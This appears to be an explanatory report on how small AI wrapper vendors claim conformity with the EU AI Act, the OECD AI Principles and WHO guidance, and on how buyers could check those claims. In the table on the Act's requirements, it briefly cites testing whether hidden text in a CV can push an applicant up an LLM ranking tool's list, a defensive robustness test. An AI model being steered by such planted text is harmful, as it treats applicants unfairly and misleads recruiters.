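# Checking Small AI Vendors' Claims to Follow the EU AI Act, OECD Principles and WHO Guidance

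## Small AI vendors and what it means to declare conformity

Many companies that sell artificial intelligence products rent access to a large language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of building their own. They write instructions for the model, connect it to a customer's data and sell the result under their own brand. A wrapper company is a firm whose product is mainly an interface, prompts and data connections around another company's model. Its upstream model provider is the firm that supplies the model.

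Customers want to know whether small vendors' AI products are safe and lawful, and vendors often answer by naming official texts. They frequently cite the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence; the AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries; and the World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI in health. The AI Act is binding law, and for some products it requires the seller to sign a formal declaration backed by penalties. The OECD and WHO texts are recommendations, and neither has a procedure through which a vendor could show that it meets them. A vendor can still claim to follow all three, usually with only its own word as support.

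### An invented clinic vendor

A hypothetical company has eight employees and a turnover of €2 million a year. It sells medical clinics an assistant that answers staff questions from the clinic's own protocols and drafts letters to patients. The assistant uses a language model owned by a large commercial supplier. The company accesses the model over the internet through a programming interface (API) and pays by use. Its web page describes the assistant as "aligned with the OECD, the EU AI Act and WHO guidance".

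The clinic vendor writes the prompts, the standing instructions sent to the model with each question. It also decides which documents the software retrieves for the model, designs the screen that nurses and doctors see, and keeps the logs. But it never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the answers, and it knows little about the text the supplier used to train the model. The supplier also decides when to update or retire a model version, so the assistant can start answering a question about dosage differently even though nobody at the vendor has changed anything.

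Paul and Nandy (2026) divide responsibility for documentation in much the same way in *Governance-as-Code*, which proposes turning the AI Act's requirements into automatic software tests. On their reading of the Act, the downstream firm documents its retrieved material and any training data it adds. For the model itself, the firm relies on a summary of training content that the Act obliges the upstream provider to publish.

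Control over the outer layers also creates a problem, because a vendor can change them after the assessment. Paul and Nandy imagine a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness and has passed its assessment. Three weeks later the firm rebuilds the chatbot's document index, and the share of answers with made-up content rises from 4% to 9%. The model's weights have not changed, so in their view nothing in the Act clearly triggers a new assessment. The numbers are illustrative, but the clinic vendor makes a similar change whenever a clinic uploads new protocols.

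### Who assesses, and what a declaration contains

The vocabulary for sorting such claims comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their standard 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. So the broad wording of a set of principles does not by itself rule out assessing a product against them, provided somebody writes down what the product has to do.

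The standard distinguishes assessments by who performs them:

- **First-party assessment** is the supplier's own work. The clinic vendor performs one when it runs its assistant on two hundred sample questions and grades the answers. If it hires a consultant to do the grading under its direction, the assessment is still first-party.
- **Second-party assessment** comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a clinic that tries the assistant before buying. ISO/IEC also place consumer organisations here, and even regulators acting to protect the public.
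- **Third-party assessment** comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

ISO/IEC use "declaration" for a supplier's statement, based on an assessment, that its product fulfils the requirements. They call the same statement from a third party a "certification". The term "self-certification" blurs the two, and ISO/IEC advise against it.

Under ISO/IEC 17050-1, *Conformity assessment* (2004, reviewed and confirmed in 2025), a declaration must carry a unique identifier, the issuer's name and address, a description that identifies the exact product, a complete list of the requirements, a date and place, any limits on its validity, and the signature of a named person with authority to sign. It must rest on the results of real testing, auditing or inspection, whether the issuer or someone else did the work. The issuer also needs procedures for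 rechecking the declaration after a significant design change, a change in the standards, or news that the product may no longer conform. ISO/IEC recommend that someone other than the signatory review the results, which is possible but awkward in a company of eight. In 17050-2, a companion standard on the supporting file, ISO/IEC suggest that buyers and regulators may accept a declaration more readily if the issuer keeps that file and shows it on request.

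The clinic vendor's line about alignment includes hardly any of this. It has no version of the assistant, no date and no signature, and it does not identify the WHO document. "Aligned with" is also weaker than "conforms to", since it is unclear what test result would prove it false. The vendor could write a much better statement without paying an outside assessor. It could state that version 3.2 of the assistant, running on a named model, meets eleven listed requirements, that staff tested it against each of them on a given date, and that the technical director signs for the result. A clinic could check that statement, though it would still be the vendor's own claim.

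ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee, so the form alone does not create liability. Any guarantee has to come from a contract or legislation.

### Why product law accepts a maker's own word

European law has let many manufacturers declare conformity themselves for about four decades. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) traces the practice to the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, in which the European Court of Justice limited the grounds on which a member state could block goods from another. Governments could insist only on essential requirements, and they needed a proportionate way to establish that a product met them.

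The solution was the "New Approach", which ministers approved in 1985. Legislation would set only the essential requirements, and European standards would supply the technical detail. If a manufacturer followed those standards, its product would be presumed to meet the matching requirements, and in many cases the manufacturer could then simply declare conformity. The European Commission writes that product liability law made these declarations easier for public authorities to accept. A manufacturer could still have to pay if its product hurt someone, even if it had declared conformity.

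From 1989 the EU added a range of assessment procedures, from internal control, where the manufacturer does all the checking, to a full audit of the manufacturer's quality system with an outside examination of the design. The Commission advises lawmakers to choose a procedure in proportion to risk and complexity, and to avoid needlessly onerous ones. Internal control can suffice for products that are simple to design and make and pose little risk to the public. A 2008 reform put much more emphasis on market surveillance, in which authorities check goods already on sale. European self-declaration has therefore come with other protections.

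American guidance takes a similar position on when a supplier's own declaration is enough. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises agencies to weigh the risk and consequences of non-conformity against the cost of demonstrating conformity. Under this guidance, agencies have more reason to use an independent assessor if the industry has a poor record of meeting its requirements, if liability and legal penalties do little to deter non-conformity, or if a recall would work poorly.

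The clinic vendor does well on recall, because it hosts the software and can send a correction to every clinic at once. It does less well on the other criteria. A large language model is not a simple design, and nobody at the vendor can inspect its inner workings. The industry is too young to have much of a track record. Liability deters a firm that has something to lose, but damages for one serious injury could exceed what a company with €2 million in turnover can pay, unless it has good insurance. The older precedent supports self-declaration reasonably well for an assistant that books appointments, but offers little support for one whose mistakes can affect a patient's treatment. The AI Act nevertheless relies on self-assessment for many systems it treats as high-risk.

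### FactSheets, an early attempt for AI

Researchers at IBM tried to bring supplier's declarations to AI before any law required them. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) proposed that every supplier of an AI service publish a standard document covering the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (a traceable history of its data and models). The supplier would say which datasets it had used for testing, whether it knew of possible bias or other safety risks, how the service should perform on unfamiliar data, and when it had last updated the models. The paper includes two completed samples for fictitious services, one that checks fingerprints and one that finds trending topics on social media. Suppliers would issue a new version of the FactSheet whenever they changed the service, and they could add test results but never remove them.

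The proposal suits wrapper companies in one respect, because it documents the finished service. Arnold and colleagues chose this approach partly because safe components can combine into an unsafe system. They also recognised that a service might contain models from other organisations, and that its FactSheet would need to include information from those organisations. They expected market pressure to bring about this disclosure, much as retailers pass their customers' demands on to suppliers. The comparison fits the clinic vendor poorly, because a large retailer can put pressure on a small supplier, but an eight-person company that buys from one of the world's biggest AI developers mostly has to accept the documentation it is given.

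Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first. They worried that requiring outside validation while the requirements were still immature would stifle a young industry, and they hoped peer pressure would make the sheets a de facto requirement, as had happened with Energy Star labels on appliances. Third-party certification might follow, probably only for the highest-stakes uses. They also asked for standard metrics, precise enough for customers to reproduce the results, because suppliers who chose their own might pick test conditions that favored their services.

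Arnold and colleagues published a journal version of the FactSheet idea in 2019. *ABOUT ML v0 Appendix* (2021), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that works on responsible AI, includes the FactSheet questions in a longer list of documentation questions. By 2026, Paul and Nandy were grouping FactSheets with other documents that describe a system at a single moment. They point out that a document that lists an error rate of 3% will still list 3% after the real rate has reached 9%.

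The questionnaire was the main part of the FactSheet proposal that lasted. The FactSheet asked suppliers to disclose facts about a service but set no requirements that the service had to meet, so in one way it was never quite a declaration of conformity. Declarations of conformity for AI that had legal force came from European product law.

### Provider and deployer

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. The clinics in the example are deployers.

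*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a product running on another firm's model involves two regulated objects: the general-purpose model, for which the upstream company answers, and the AI system around it, which has its own provider. The clinic vendor, a company of eight, is a customer of the model company, but it is also the provider of the clinic assistant.

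*Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for small and medium-sized firms, warns that simply putting its own logo on an API wrapper can quickly make a company a provider, with all the duties of one. A similar rule has long applied to ordinary goods. According to the European Commission, an importer or distributor that markets a product under its own name takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. Without such a rule, a seller could gain customers' trust and leave the legal duties with a company they have never dealt with.

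A shop that resells the model company's own assistant, unchanged and under that company's brand, has not put its own name on the product. A clinic chain that built an internal tool on an openly available model and offered it to staff under the chain's name, however, would count as a provider on the guide's reading. *Responsible AI in Business* is practical advice, not law, and it says that many of the Act's definitions will become clear only through practice and court decisions. The research literature also uses these terms loosely. Paul and Nandy, for example, sometimes call the downstream firm a "deployer" where a firm selling under its own name would normally be the provider.

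How much a provider has to do depends on the system's risk. For a low-risk system, the German guide lists little beyond telling people that they are dealing with an AI. A high-risk system requires risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Which requirements apply to the clinic vendor depends on what its assistant is for, and a claim of alignment on its website does not establish that.

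### How many vendors there are

There seems to be no reliable count of wrapper companies. The usual estimate is "thousands", which is better treated as an assumption than a measurement. "Wrapper company" is not a legal category, and a firm's entry in a business register does not normally show whose model its product runs on. Registration under the AI Act will not provide a count either, because providers of low-risk systems, who are probably the majority, have no general duty to register them. The total also depends on whether it covers only firms that sell a wrapped model to outside customers or also every business that runs a branded chatbot for its own staff. The German guide would treat those businesses as providers too, and including them makes the total far larger.

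The clinic vendor's one line of web copy therefore raises three questions. What does a vendor claim when it names these texts, and which parts of the claim have legal force? What evidence could confirm or refute the claim, and who can examine it? Can anyone check such claims for thousands of firms, many of them no bigger than this one?

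## What vendors claim under the OECD, WHO and EU texts

### How far each wording commits a vendor

Vendors use a few stock phrases to link their products to official texts, and no standard defines most of them. ISO/IEC define "declaration" and "certification", but vendors mostly use looser words on their web pages. The table below lists common phrases from weakest to strongest, with a plain reading of each.

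| Wording | Plain reading | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Inspired by" | Someone at the vendor had the text in mind | Almost nothing, short of proof that nobody there had read it |
| "Aligned with" | The product and the text point in the same direction | A practice that plainly contradicts the text, such as hiding the use of AI from the people it affects |
| "Ready for" | The vendor has already done the work that a coming rule will require | Any required item that is missing on the day of the claim |
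| "Compliant with" | The product meets every requirement that applies to it | One unmet requirement |
| "Certified" | An outside body examined the product against named requirements and issued a certificate | No certificate, an expired one, or one that covers something else |

A buyer learns no more from "compliant with the OECD AI Principles" than from "aligned with the OECD AI Principles". "Compliant" sounds firmer, but the principles contain no list of requirements that a vendor could fail. Certificates can also mislead when they cover less than a buyer assumes. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate for it does not show whether a given product works.

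A short claim can still be informative. *Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets employees question their company's databases in ordinary language. One component, Governance AI, checks requests for data by sending them to a GPT model through an API, along with the contracts and policies that cover the data. The model returns warnings about possible breaches, for example of privacy rules. The component is built much like a wrapper product, with a system prompt and another company's model. Tonnarelli and colleagues write that it is "classified as limited risk" under the EU AI Act, and that users must therefore be told that an AI generated the warnings.

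"Limited risk" is common shorthand for systems whose main requirement under the Act is to be disclosed as AI. An outsider can test both the category and the consequence stated in the sentence. A lawyer can compare the tool's purpose with the Act's high-risk uses, and anyone with an account can look for the notice on the warnings. Tonnarelli and colleagues do not say who made the classification or why. The classification looks plausible for a component that advises a data owner, who then approves or refuses the request. It might be different if a customer used the wider system to evaluate employees.

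### The OECD AI Principles

The principles that vendors cite are in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which its member governments revised in 2023 and again in 2024. It has five values-based principles:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should bring benefits for people and the planet, such as lower inequality and a protected environment.
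2. Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, which for the OECD include fairness and privacy. Companies should build in safeguards such as human oversight, including against misuse.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI, and anyone whom an output harms should have enough information to challenge it.
4. Robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly under foreseeable use and misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that risks undue harm.
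5. Accountability. Companies should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risk in every phase of a system's life.

A second part gives governments five recommendations, on matters such as research funding and retraining workers, which a vendor cannot carry out.

An OECD recommendation is not legally binding. It expresses a political commitment by the governments that adhere to it, and companies cannot adhere. But the OECD calls on "all AI actors" to put the five principles into practice according to their roles. The term covers anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including organisations that only deploy one. This includes both the clinic vendor and its customers.

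The OECD principles do not define a threshold for compliance. They ask for explanations "where feasible and useful", safeguards suited to the context and systems without "unreasonable" safety risks. They specify no error rate, test method or minimum number of safeguards, and the OECD has no procedure for certifying products. Its monitoring covers how governments implement the recommendation. A vendor that explains almost nothing can reply that more explanation was not feasible, and the principles give no test for deciding whether that is true.

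The OECD says its principles are complementary and should be considered as a whole, so a vendor with an excellent privacy policy but no record of how its system reached its outputs can fairly claim to follow only part of the text. The 2024 revision added language about overriding or safely retiring a harmful system and an explicit mention of environmental sustainability, so a vendor that checked itself against the 2019 wording may have missed both.

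### Sixty tenets: one way to make the principles testable

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds its own language models, tried to turn the OECD principles into instructions specific enough to test. Its Jamba Team reported in *Jamba-1.5* (2024) that it had written 60 "tenets", each describing behaviour the model should avoid, and mapped them to the principles. For the first four principles, the team also prepared examples that could be used to train and test the model. One stated aim was to make errors easy to recognise, since a departure from a written tenet is plainly a bug.

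The team handled accountability, the fifth principle, differently. It interpreted the principle as the company's responsibility for its models, which AI21 would show by being open with customers, regulators and independent third parties. As evidence, it cited its work with the OECD and its second place, as of May 2024, in a Stanford index of model developers' transparency. Treating accountability separately seems sensible, because test questions can show whether a model gives dangerous advice but not whether anyone at the company will answer for the harm.

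The clinic vendor could do something similar on a smaller scale. The OECD's transparency principle includes giving people the means to challenge an output. The vendor might turn this into a rule that the assistant must never state a dosage without showing the passage of the clinic's protocol it relied on. It could then ask fifty dosage questions and count the answers that lack a passage. A clinic could repeat the test with its own questions.

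The vendor still has to decide how many failures out of fifty are acceptable, because the OECD sets no limit, and what each principle means in practice. A competitor might write a much easier tenet for the same principle. A failed test therefore refutes only the claim that the assistant follows the vendor's tenet. Whether that tenet does justice to the OECD's principle is debatable, but a buyer can at least read it and disagree.

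The Jamba Team promised to publish all 60 tenets, but *Jamba-1.5* reports no pass rates for them. It does report results on general tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The larger Jamba model scored 58.3 on that test, slightly below Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 60.7. These scores can be used to compare models, but they are not evidence of whether the Jamba model follows the tenets.

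A wrapper company also cannot simply adopt such a mapping from its upstream model provider. The Jamba Team notes that customers can change the model's behavior through further training, system messages and prompts. AI21 offers this as a feature, so the clinic vendor's own instructions could make its assistant violate a tenet that the original model followed. The vendor would need to rerun the tests on its finished assistant.

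### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD runs one scheme in which companies publicly report their practices. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and which produced an international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code builds on the OECD AI Principles. At the G7's request, the OECD then looked for ways to monitor who was following the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a standard set of questions that opened in February 2025. Organisations answer about themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers.

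The first round drew 25 reports, many of them from large technology companies. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. The new version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. A wrapper company would normally answer as an application developer. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by the launch.

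By late November 2026 the OECD's public list held 60 reports, 35 of them published since the start of October. They came from about 44 organisations, many of which had filed twice. The list gives each filer's name and country but not its size. Nearly half of the 44 are recognisably large, among them Microsoft, Hitachi and RATP, the Paris transport operator. The remaining 25 or so include Cohere, a well-funded Canadian model developer, and a Korean preparatory school, so the number of small companies must be lower than that. Vendors like the clinic company are usually estimated to number in the thousands, so very few have filed.

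Only a little over a third of the organisations that the OECD named in May as having pledged have a report among those published since October. Mistral AI, Capgemini and many smaller French firms are among those without one. They have not missed a deadline, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and only encouraged filing by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. Still, a vendor that advertised its pledge in May may have published no report by November.

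OECD staff do not assess the substance of a Hiroshima report. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may also ask for supporting information, which stays private. Organisations that commit to the code and file a report appear under a "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process), which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD also warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so a Hiroshima report does not prove to a clinic that a vendor complies with the AI Act.

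The main sanction is removal from the brand page, which the OECD may impose if an organisation has not filed for more than a year, gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its own report. OECD staff do not test the answers, so someone else would usually have to discover a discrepancy first. Nine organisations from the first round, including AI21, had not filed again by late November 2026, although their reports were all more than a year old.

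A report is still more useful than a slogan because it records a named company's specific, dated answers, which customers, journalists and former employees can compare with what they know. If the clinic vendor reported that it retests its assistant whenever the upstream model changes, a clinic could ask for the results of the last retest.

### The 2026 due diligence guidance

In February 2026 the OECD published its *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which gives companies a process to follow. The OECD (2026) wrote it to help businesses apply both the AI Principles and its older guidelines for multinational enterprises. The process has six steps:

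1. Build responsible conduct into the company's policies and management.
2. Identify and assess the harm that its activities cause or could cause.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Help to remedy harm where appropriate.

The guidance is mainly for multinational companies, but it also covers small ones. The OECD sorts companies into those that supply inputs, those that design, adapt or operate AI systems, and those that only use them. The clinic vendor belongs in the second group because it adapts an existing model and operates the result for customers. The OECD expects small firms to carry out due diligence in proportion to their size, their involvement in a harm and the harm's severity. It recognises that a young company tends to spend its limited money on getting a product to market. It suggests that small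 firms share costs through industry initiatives, and it encourages larger business partners to support them.

A claim to follow these six steps is easier to check than a claim to follow the principles, because the steps should produce records. A vendor that has taken the second step can provide a written assessment of possible harms, and one that has taken the fourth can show what it measured afterwards. If the clinic vendor said it followed the guidance but could provide neither, a clinic would have good reason to disbelieve it.

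Vendors largely decide what those documents contain. The OECD deliberately prescribes no fixed set of risks and expects each company to set its own priorities. One clinic vendor might focus on wrong dosages and another on leaks of patient data, and both could truthfully say they had followed the process. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a response from a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, calls the failure to identify AI's many human and environmental risks "a serious gap". The OECD left the risks open so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. That is reasonable when models change every few months, but it leaves buyers without a common list for comparing vendors.

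The OECD describes the guidance as voluntary and says that nobody should rely on it as "a blueprint for compliance" with legal requirements, and that its practical examples are not an exhaustive checklist. The guidance has no certificate, but there is a route for complaints. Governments that have signed up to the OECD's guidelines for multinationals maintain National Contact Points, which promote those guidelines and handle alleged violations, and the OECD suggests that these offices draw on the new guidance. Because the guidelines are for multinationals, it is unclear how useful this route would be against an eight-person company that sells in one country.

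### WHO's guidance on AI in health

"WHO guidance" could mean more than one document. In 2021 WHO published general guidance on AI for health, with six principles that twenty experts had agreed on. They cover protecting people's autonomy; human well-being and safety; transparency; responsibility and accountability; inclusiveness and equity; and responsive, sustainable AI. Like the OECD's five principles, they include no threshold for meeting them.

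WHO's 2024 sequel, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, is the document most relevant to the clinic assistant. Its subtitle describes it as guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and scans. WHO also includes language models that handle only text. The guidance divides the work among three roles. A developer builds the general-purpose model. A provider adapts it or integrates it into a product, often through an API, and a deployer, such as a hospital, uses the product. The clinic vendor is a provider under both this guidance and the AI Act.

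WHO's summary chart of recommended actions is awkward for API-based vendors because they work at the provision stage, for which it lists actions only for governments. For the development stage, the chart lists actions for both governments and developers. Developers should, for example, design for accuracy, involve a wide range of people and pay data workers fairly. For the deployment stage, it lists actions for governments and deployers, who should avoid unsuitable settings and warn users about known risks and errors. A later chapter does discuss the continuing responsibilities of developers and providers once a product is in use.

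At the provision stage, WHO wants governments to:

- give a regulatory agency the job of assessing and approving these models for health use;
- require proof of performance and compliance with medical device rules;
- require impact assessments that third parties audit and that the public can read;
- require transparency about source code and data inputs;
- enforce data protection law for the information that users enter.

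A company cannot assign a regulator, so it makes little sense for the clinic vendor to claim alignment with that recommendation. The vendor could, however, voluntarily do what WHO wants governments to require, such as publishing an impact assessment that an outside auditor has checked or releasing test results for its current version. "We publish the audited impact assessment that WHO recommends governments require" is a narrower claim than "aligned with WHO guidance", and a clinic could verify it by downloading the assessment.

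WHO also restricts use of its name. The copyright page of the 2024 guidance forbids users of the work from suggesting that WHO endorses a particular company or product, and from using the WHO logo. A chapter of WHO's internal manual, written for the institutions it officially collaborates with, states that attaching WHO's name or emblem to a product implies endorsement and always needs the Director-General's prior authorisation. The First World Health Assembly called for measures against unauthorised use, especially commercial use in trade marks and labels. According to another chapter of the manual, most member states have since passed laws to protect the name and emblem.

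These rules probably leave a vendor free to cite a WHO document by its title and explain how it used the document. A "WHO" badge beside a product's name comes much closer to the commercial labelling that the Assembly had in mind. The clinic vendor's line falls somewhere in between, and whether it is allowed would depend on national law. The OECD takes a similar position on its due diligence guidance. Users may adapt the text, but they may not use the OECD logo without permission or suggest that the OECD endorses their work.

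### The EU's law and its voluntary schemes

References to the EU can be ambiguous too, because several voluntary schemes exist alongside the binding AI Act. One is the AI Pact, a set of pledges that the European Commission opened for signature in September 2024, before most of the Act applied. Signatories pledged to adopt a strategy for governing their AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk and improve their staff's understanding of AI. A buyer can check whether a vendor signed, but would need other evidence that the vendor kept its pledges.

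Voluntary codes add to the confusion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant for companies that supply models. If the clinic vendor's model provider has signed it, the vendor can truthfully say so, but the signature covers only the provider's model, not the vendor's prompts, documents or screens. Under the Act, the Commission and member states also encourage codes of conduct in which providers of lower-risk systems voluntarily apply some of the high-risk requirements. A vendor that follows such a code is doing more than the Act requires, and it should say which requirements it has adopted.

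Even a claim about the Act itself means little unless the vendor also states its role, its product's risk category and a date. For a low-risk product, "compliant with the EU AI Act" can be true and easy to achieve, because few duties apply. The date matters because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Until those rules apply, a vendor with a high-risk product can call itself compliant without having done anything to meet them. In this case "ready for the high-risk rules" is the stronger claim, although it usually sounds weaker, because it means the vendor has already done that work.

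### The clinic vendor's sentence, taken apart

The clinic vendor described its assistant as "aligned with the OECD, the EU AI Act and WHO guidance". That phrase contains or implies at least eight claims that need different treatment.

| Claim | Mark | What a clinic could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is aligned with "the OECD" | Empty | Nothing, since the OECD is an organisation and the vendor names no text |
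| It follows the five OECD AI Principles | Checkable once made precise | The version of the text, the vendor's own tenets for each principle and the test results |
| The vendor is the assistant's provider under the AI Act | Checkable | The name under which the vendor sells the assistant, and who developed it |
| The assistant belongs to a particular risk category | Checkable once made precise | A written statement of what the assistant is for, and the reasoning that leads to the category |
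| It meets the AI Act's duties for that category | Checkable once made precise | A list of the duties, the evidence for each and a date |
| It follows WHO's six principles | Checkable once made precise | The title of the document, and tenets and results as for the OECD |
| It follows WHO's recommendations to governments | Empty | Nothing, unless the vendor names a measure that it has adopted voluntarily |
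| WHO or the OECD has approved the assistant, which the vendor does not say but a hurried reader may assume | Checkable | The written authorisation |

The vendor could fix much of this vagueness itself with a few days of writing and testing. It should settle the assistant's risk category first, because it needs the category to list the assistant's legal duties, and check the category again whenever the assistant's purpose changes.

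## How self-assessment works under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the vendor decides which risk category its product belongs in. If the product is high-risk, the vendor usually carries out the remaining steps too: it works out its legal role, meets a list of requirements, checks its own work, signs a declaration and registers the product. Authorities can inspect the result, but for most high-risk uses nobody outside the company has to approve the product before it goes on sale.

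Depending on the clinic assistant's purpose, either most of the steps don't apply to it or it needs an outside assessor, so a second invented product illustrates this procedure better. A small wrapper company sells recruiters a tool that reads CVs with another firm's language model and ranks the applicants.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of the procedure is not yet compulsory. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains in its recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

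The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the amendments, sets out the new timetable:

- **2 February 2025:** bans on certain practices, and a duty to support staff in understanding AI, which the Omnibus has since softened.
- **2 August 2026:** the transparency duties in Article 50. Vendors of generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.
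- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on conformity assessment, declarations and registration come later in the chapter, so formally they already apply. But they probably have no practical effect before December 2027, because the Omnibus did postpone the article that defines high-risk systems.

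*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is fair for the technical requirements, which are almost the same as before, but small firms did gain something on paperwork.

### Classifying the system

The European Commission describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is that the system is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party assessment. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The CV tool is high-risk in the second way, because Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

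Both routes depend on the product's intended purpose, which the vendor defines. In the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the intended purpose includes what the provider writes in instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials". A careless sentence on a website can therefore move a product into a higher category.

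The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain how it reads these rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that human involvement doesn't change the category either. The CV tool is still high-risk if it ranks applicants and a recruiter makes the final choice. The guidelines are not binding, and the Portuguese firm PLMJ thinks they blur the Act's distinction between a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

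Article 6(3) contains an exemption. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's evaluation.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
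- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically. The CV tool does this, so its vendor can't use the exemption. A vendor that sold only the format converter probably could.

A vendor must still register an exempted system in the EU's public database. The Omnibus kept this duty, which lawmakers call "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the entry. The vendor must still state which condition it relies on, such as a "narrow procedural task", but it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Outsiders will therefore be able to see which condition the vendor claims, but not why. The vendor must write down its full assessment before the sale, and authorities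 can request it.

A vendor leaves even less of a trace if it decides that its product isn't on the Annex III list. It has nothing to register, and Article 6 does not require it to record its reasoning. So even after December 2027, a buyer who finds no entry for a product won't know whether it is low-risk or the vendor misread the list.

### Working out who the provider is

The wrapper company that sells the CV tool under its own name is the provider, and the recruiters who use it are deployers. Article 25 can change these roles. A customer, distributor or integrator becomes the provider in three situations:

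- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A clinic that started using its letter-drafting assistant to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

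Under the Omnibus, the original vendor would then have to supply enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many small vendors will presumably add such a sentence to their terms. A clinic that wants to adapt a product should check for one first, because it could end up with a provider's duties and no help from the vendor.

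Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it, including an AI model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The CV vendor can cite the duty and the fines when it asks a large model company for documents, although the vendor still has little bargaining power.

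The vendor needs those documents because it is responsible for the finished system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system that uses another company's model without further training. They conclude that the downstream provider is legally responsible, even though the upstream model company holds much of the evidence. If the model company does not share enough information, the provider may be unable to show that it complies, and recruiters may struggle to oversee the system.

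Outsiders can see whose name is on the product and can usually read the model company's public terms, but they can't see any private agreement between the two firms. A buyer has to ask whether one exists and what it covers.

### Meeting the requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain the substance of the high-risk rules. The examples in this table are for the CV tool.

| Article | Requirement | Example |
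|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | List the ways the ranking could disadvantage older applicants, and test a remedy for each |
| 10 | Suitable data, examined for bias | Check that the test CVs resemble those of real applicants |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the upstream model, how the tool uses it and how the vendor tested the result |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Record which version of the tool produced each ranking |
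| 13 | Instructions that let customers interpret the output | Name the kinds of CV that the tool handles badly |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter ignore or reverse a ranking |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test whether hidden text in a CV can push an applicant up the list |

If a system uses no techniques that involve training a model, Article 10 applies its data rules only to the test data. It isn't obvious whether this lighter rule covers wrapper companies like the CV vendor, which trains nothing but relies on a model that somebody else trained. A vendor that uses the lighter rule should record its reasoning.

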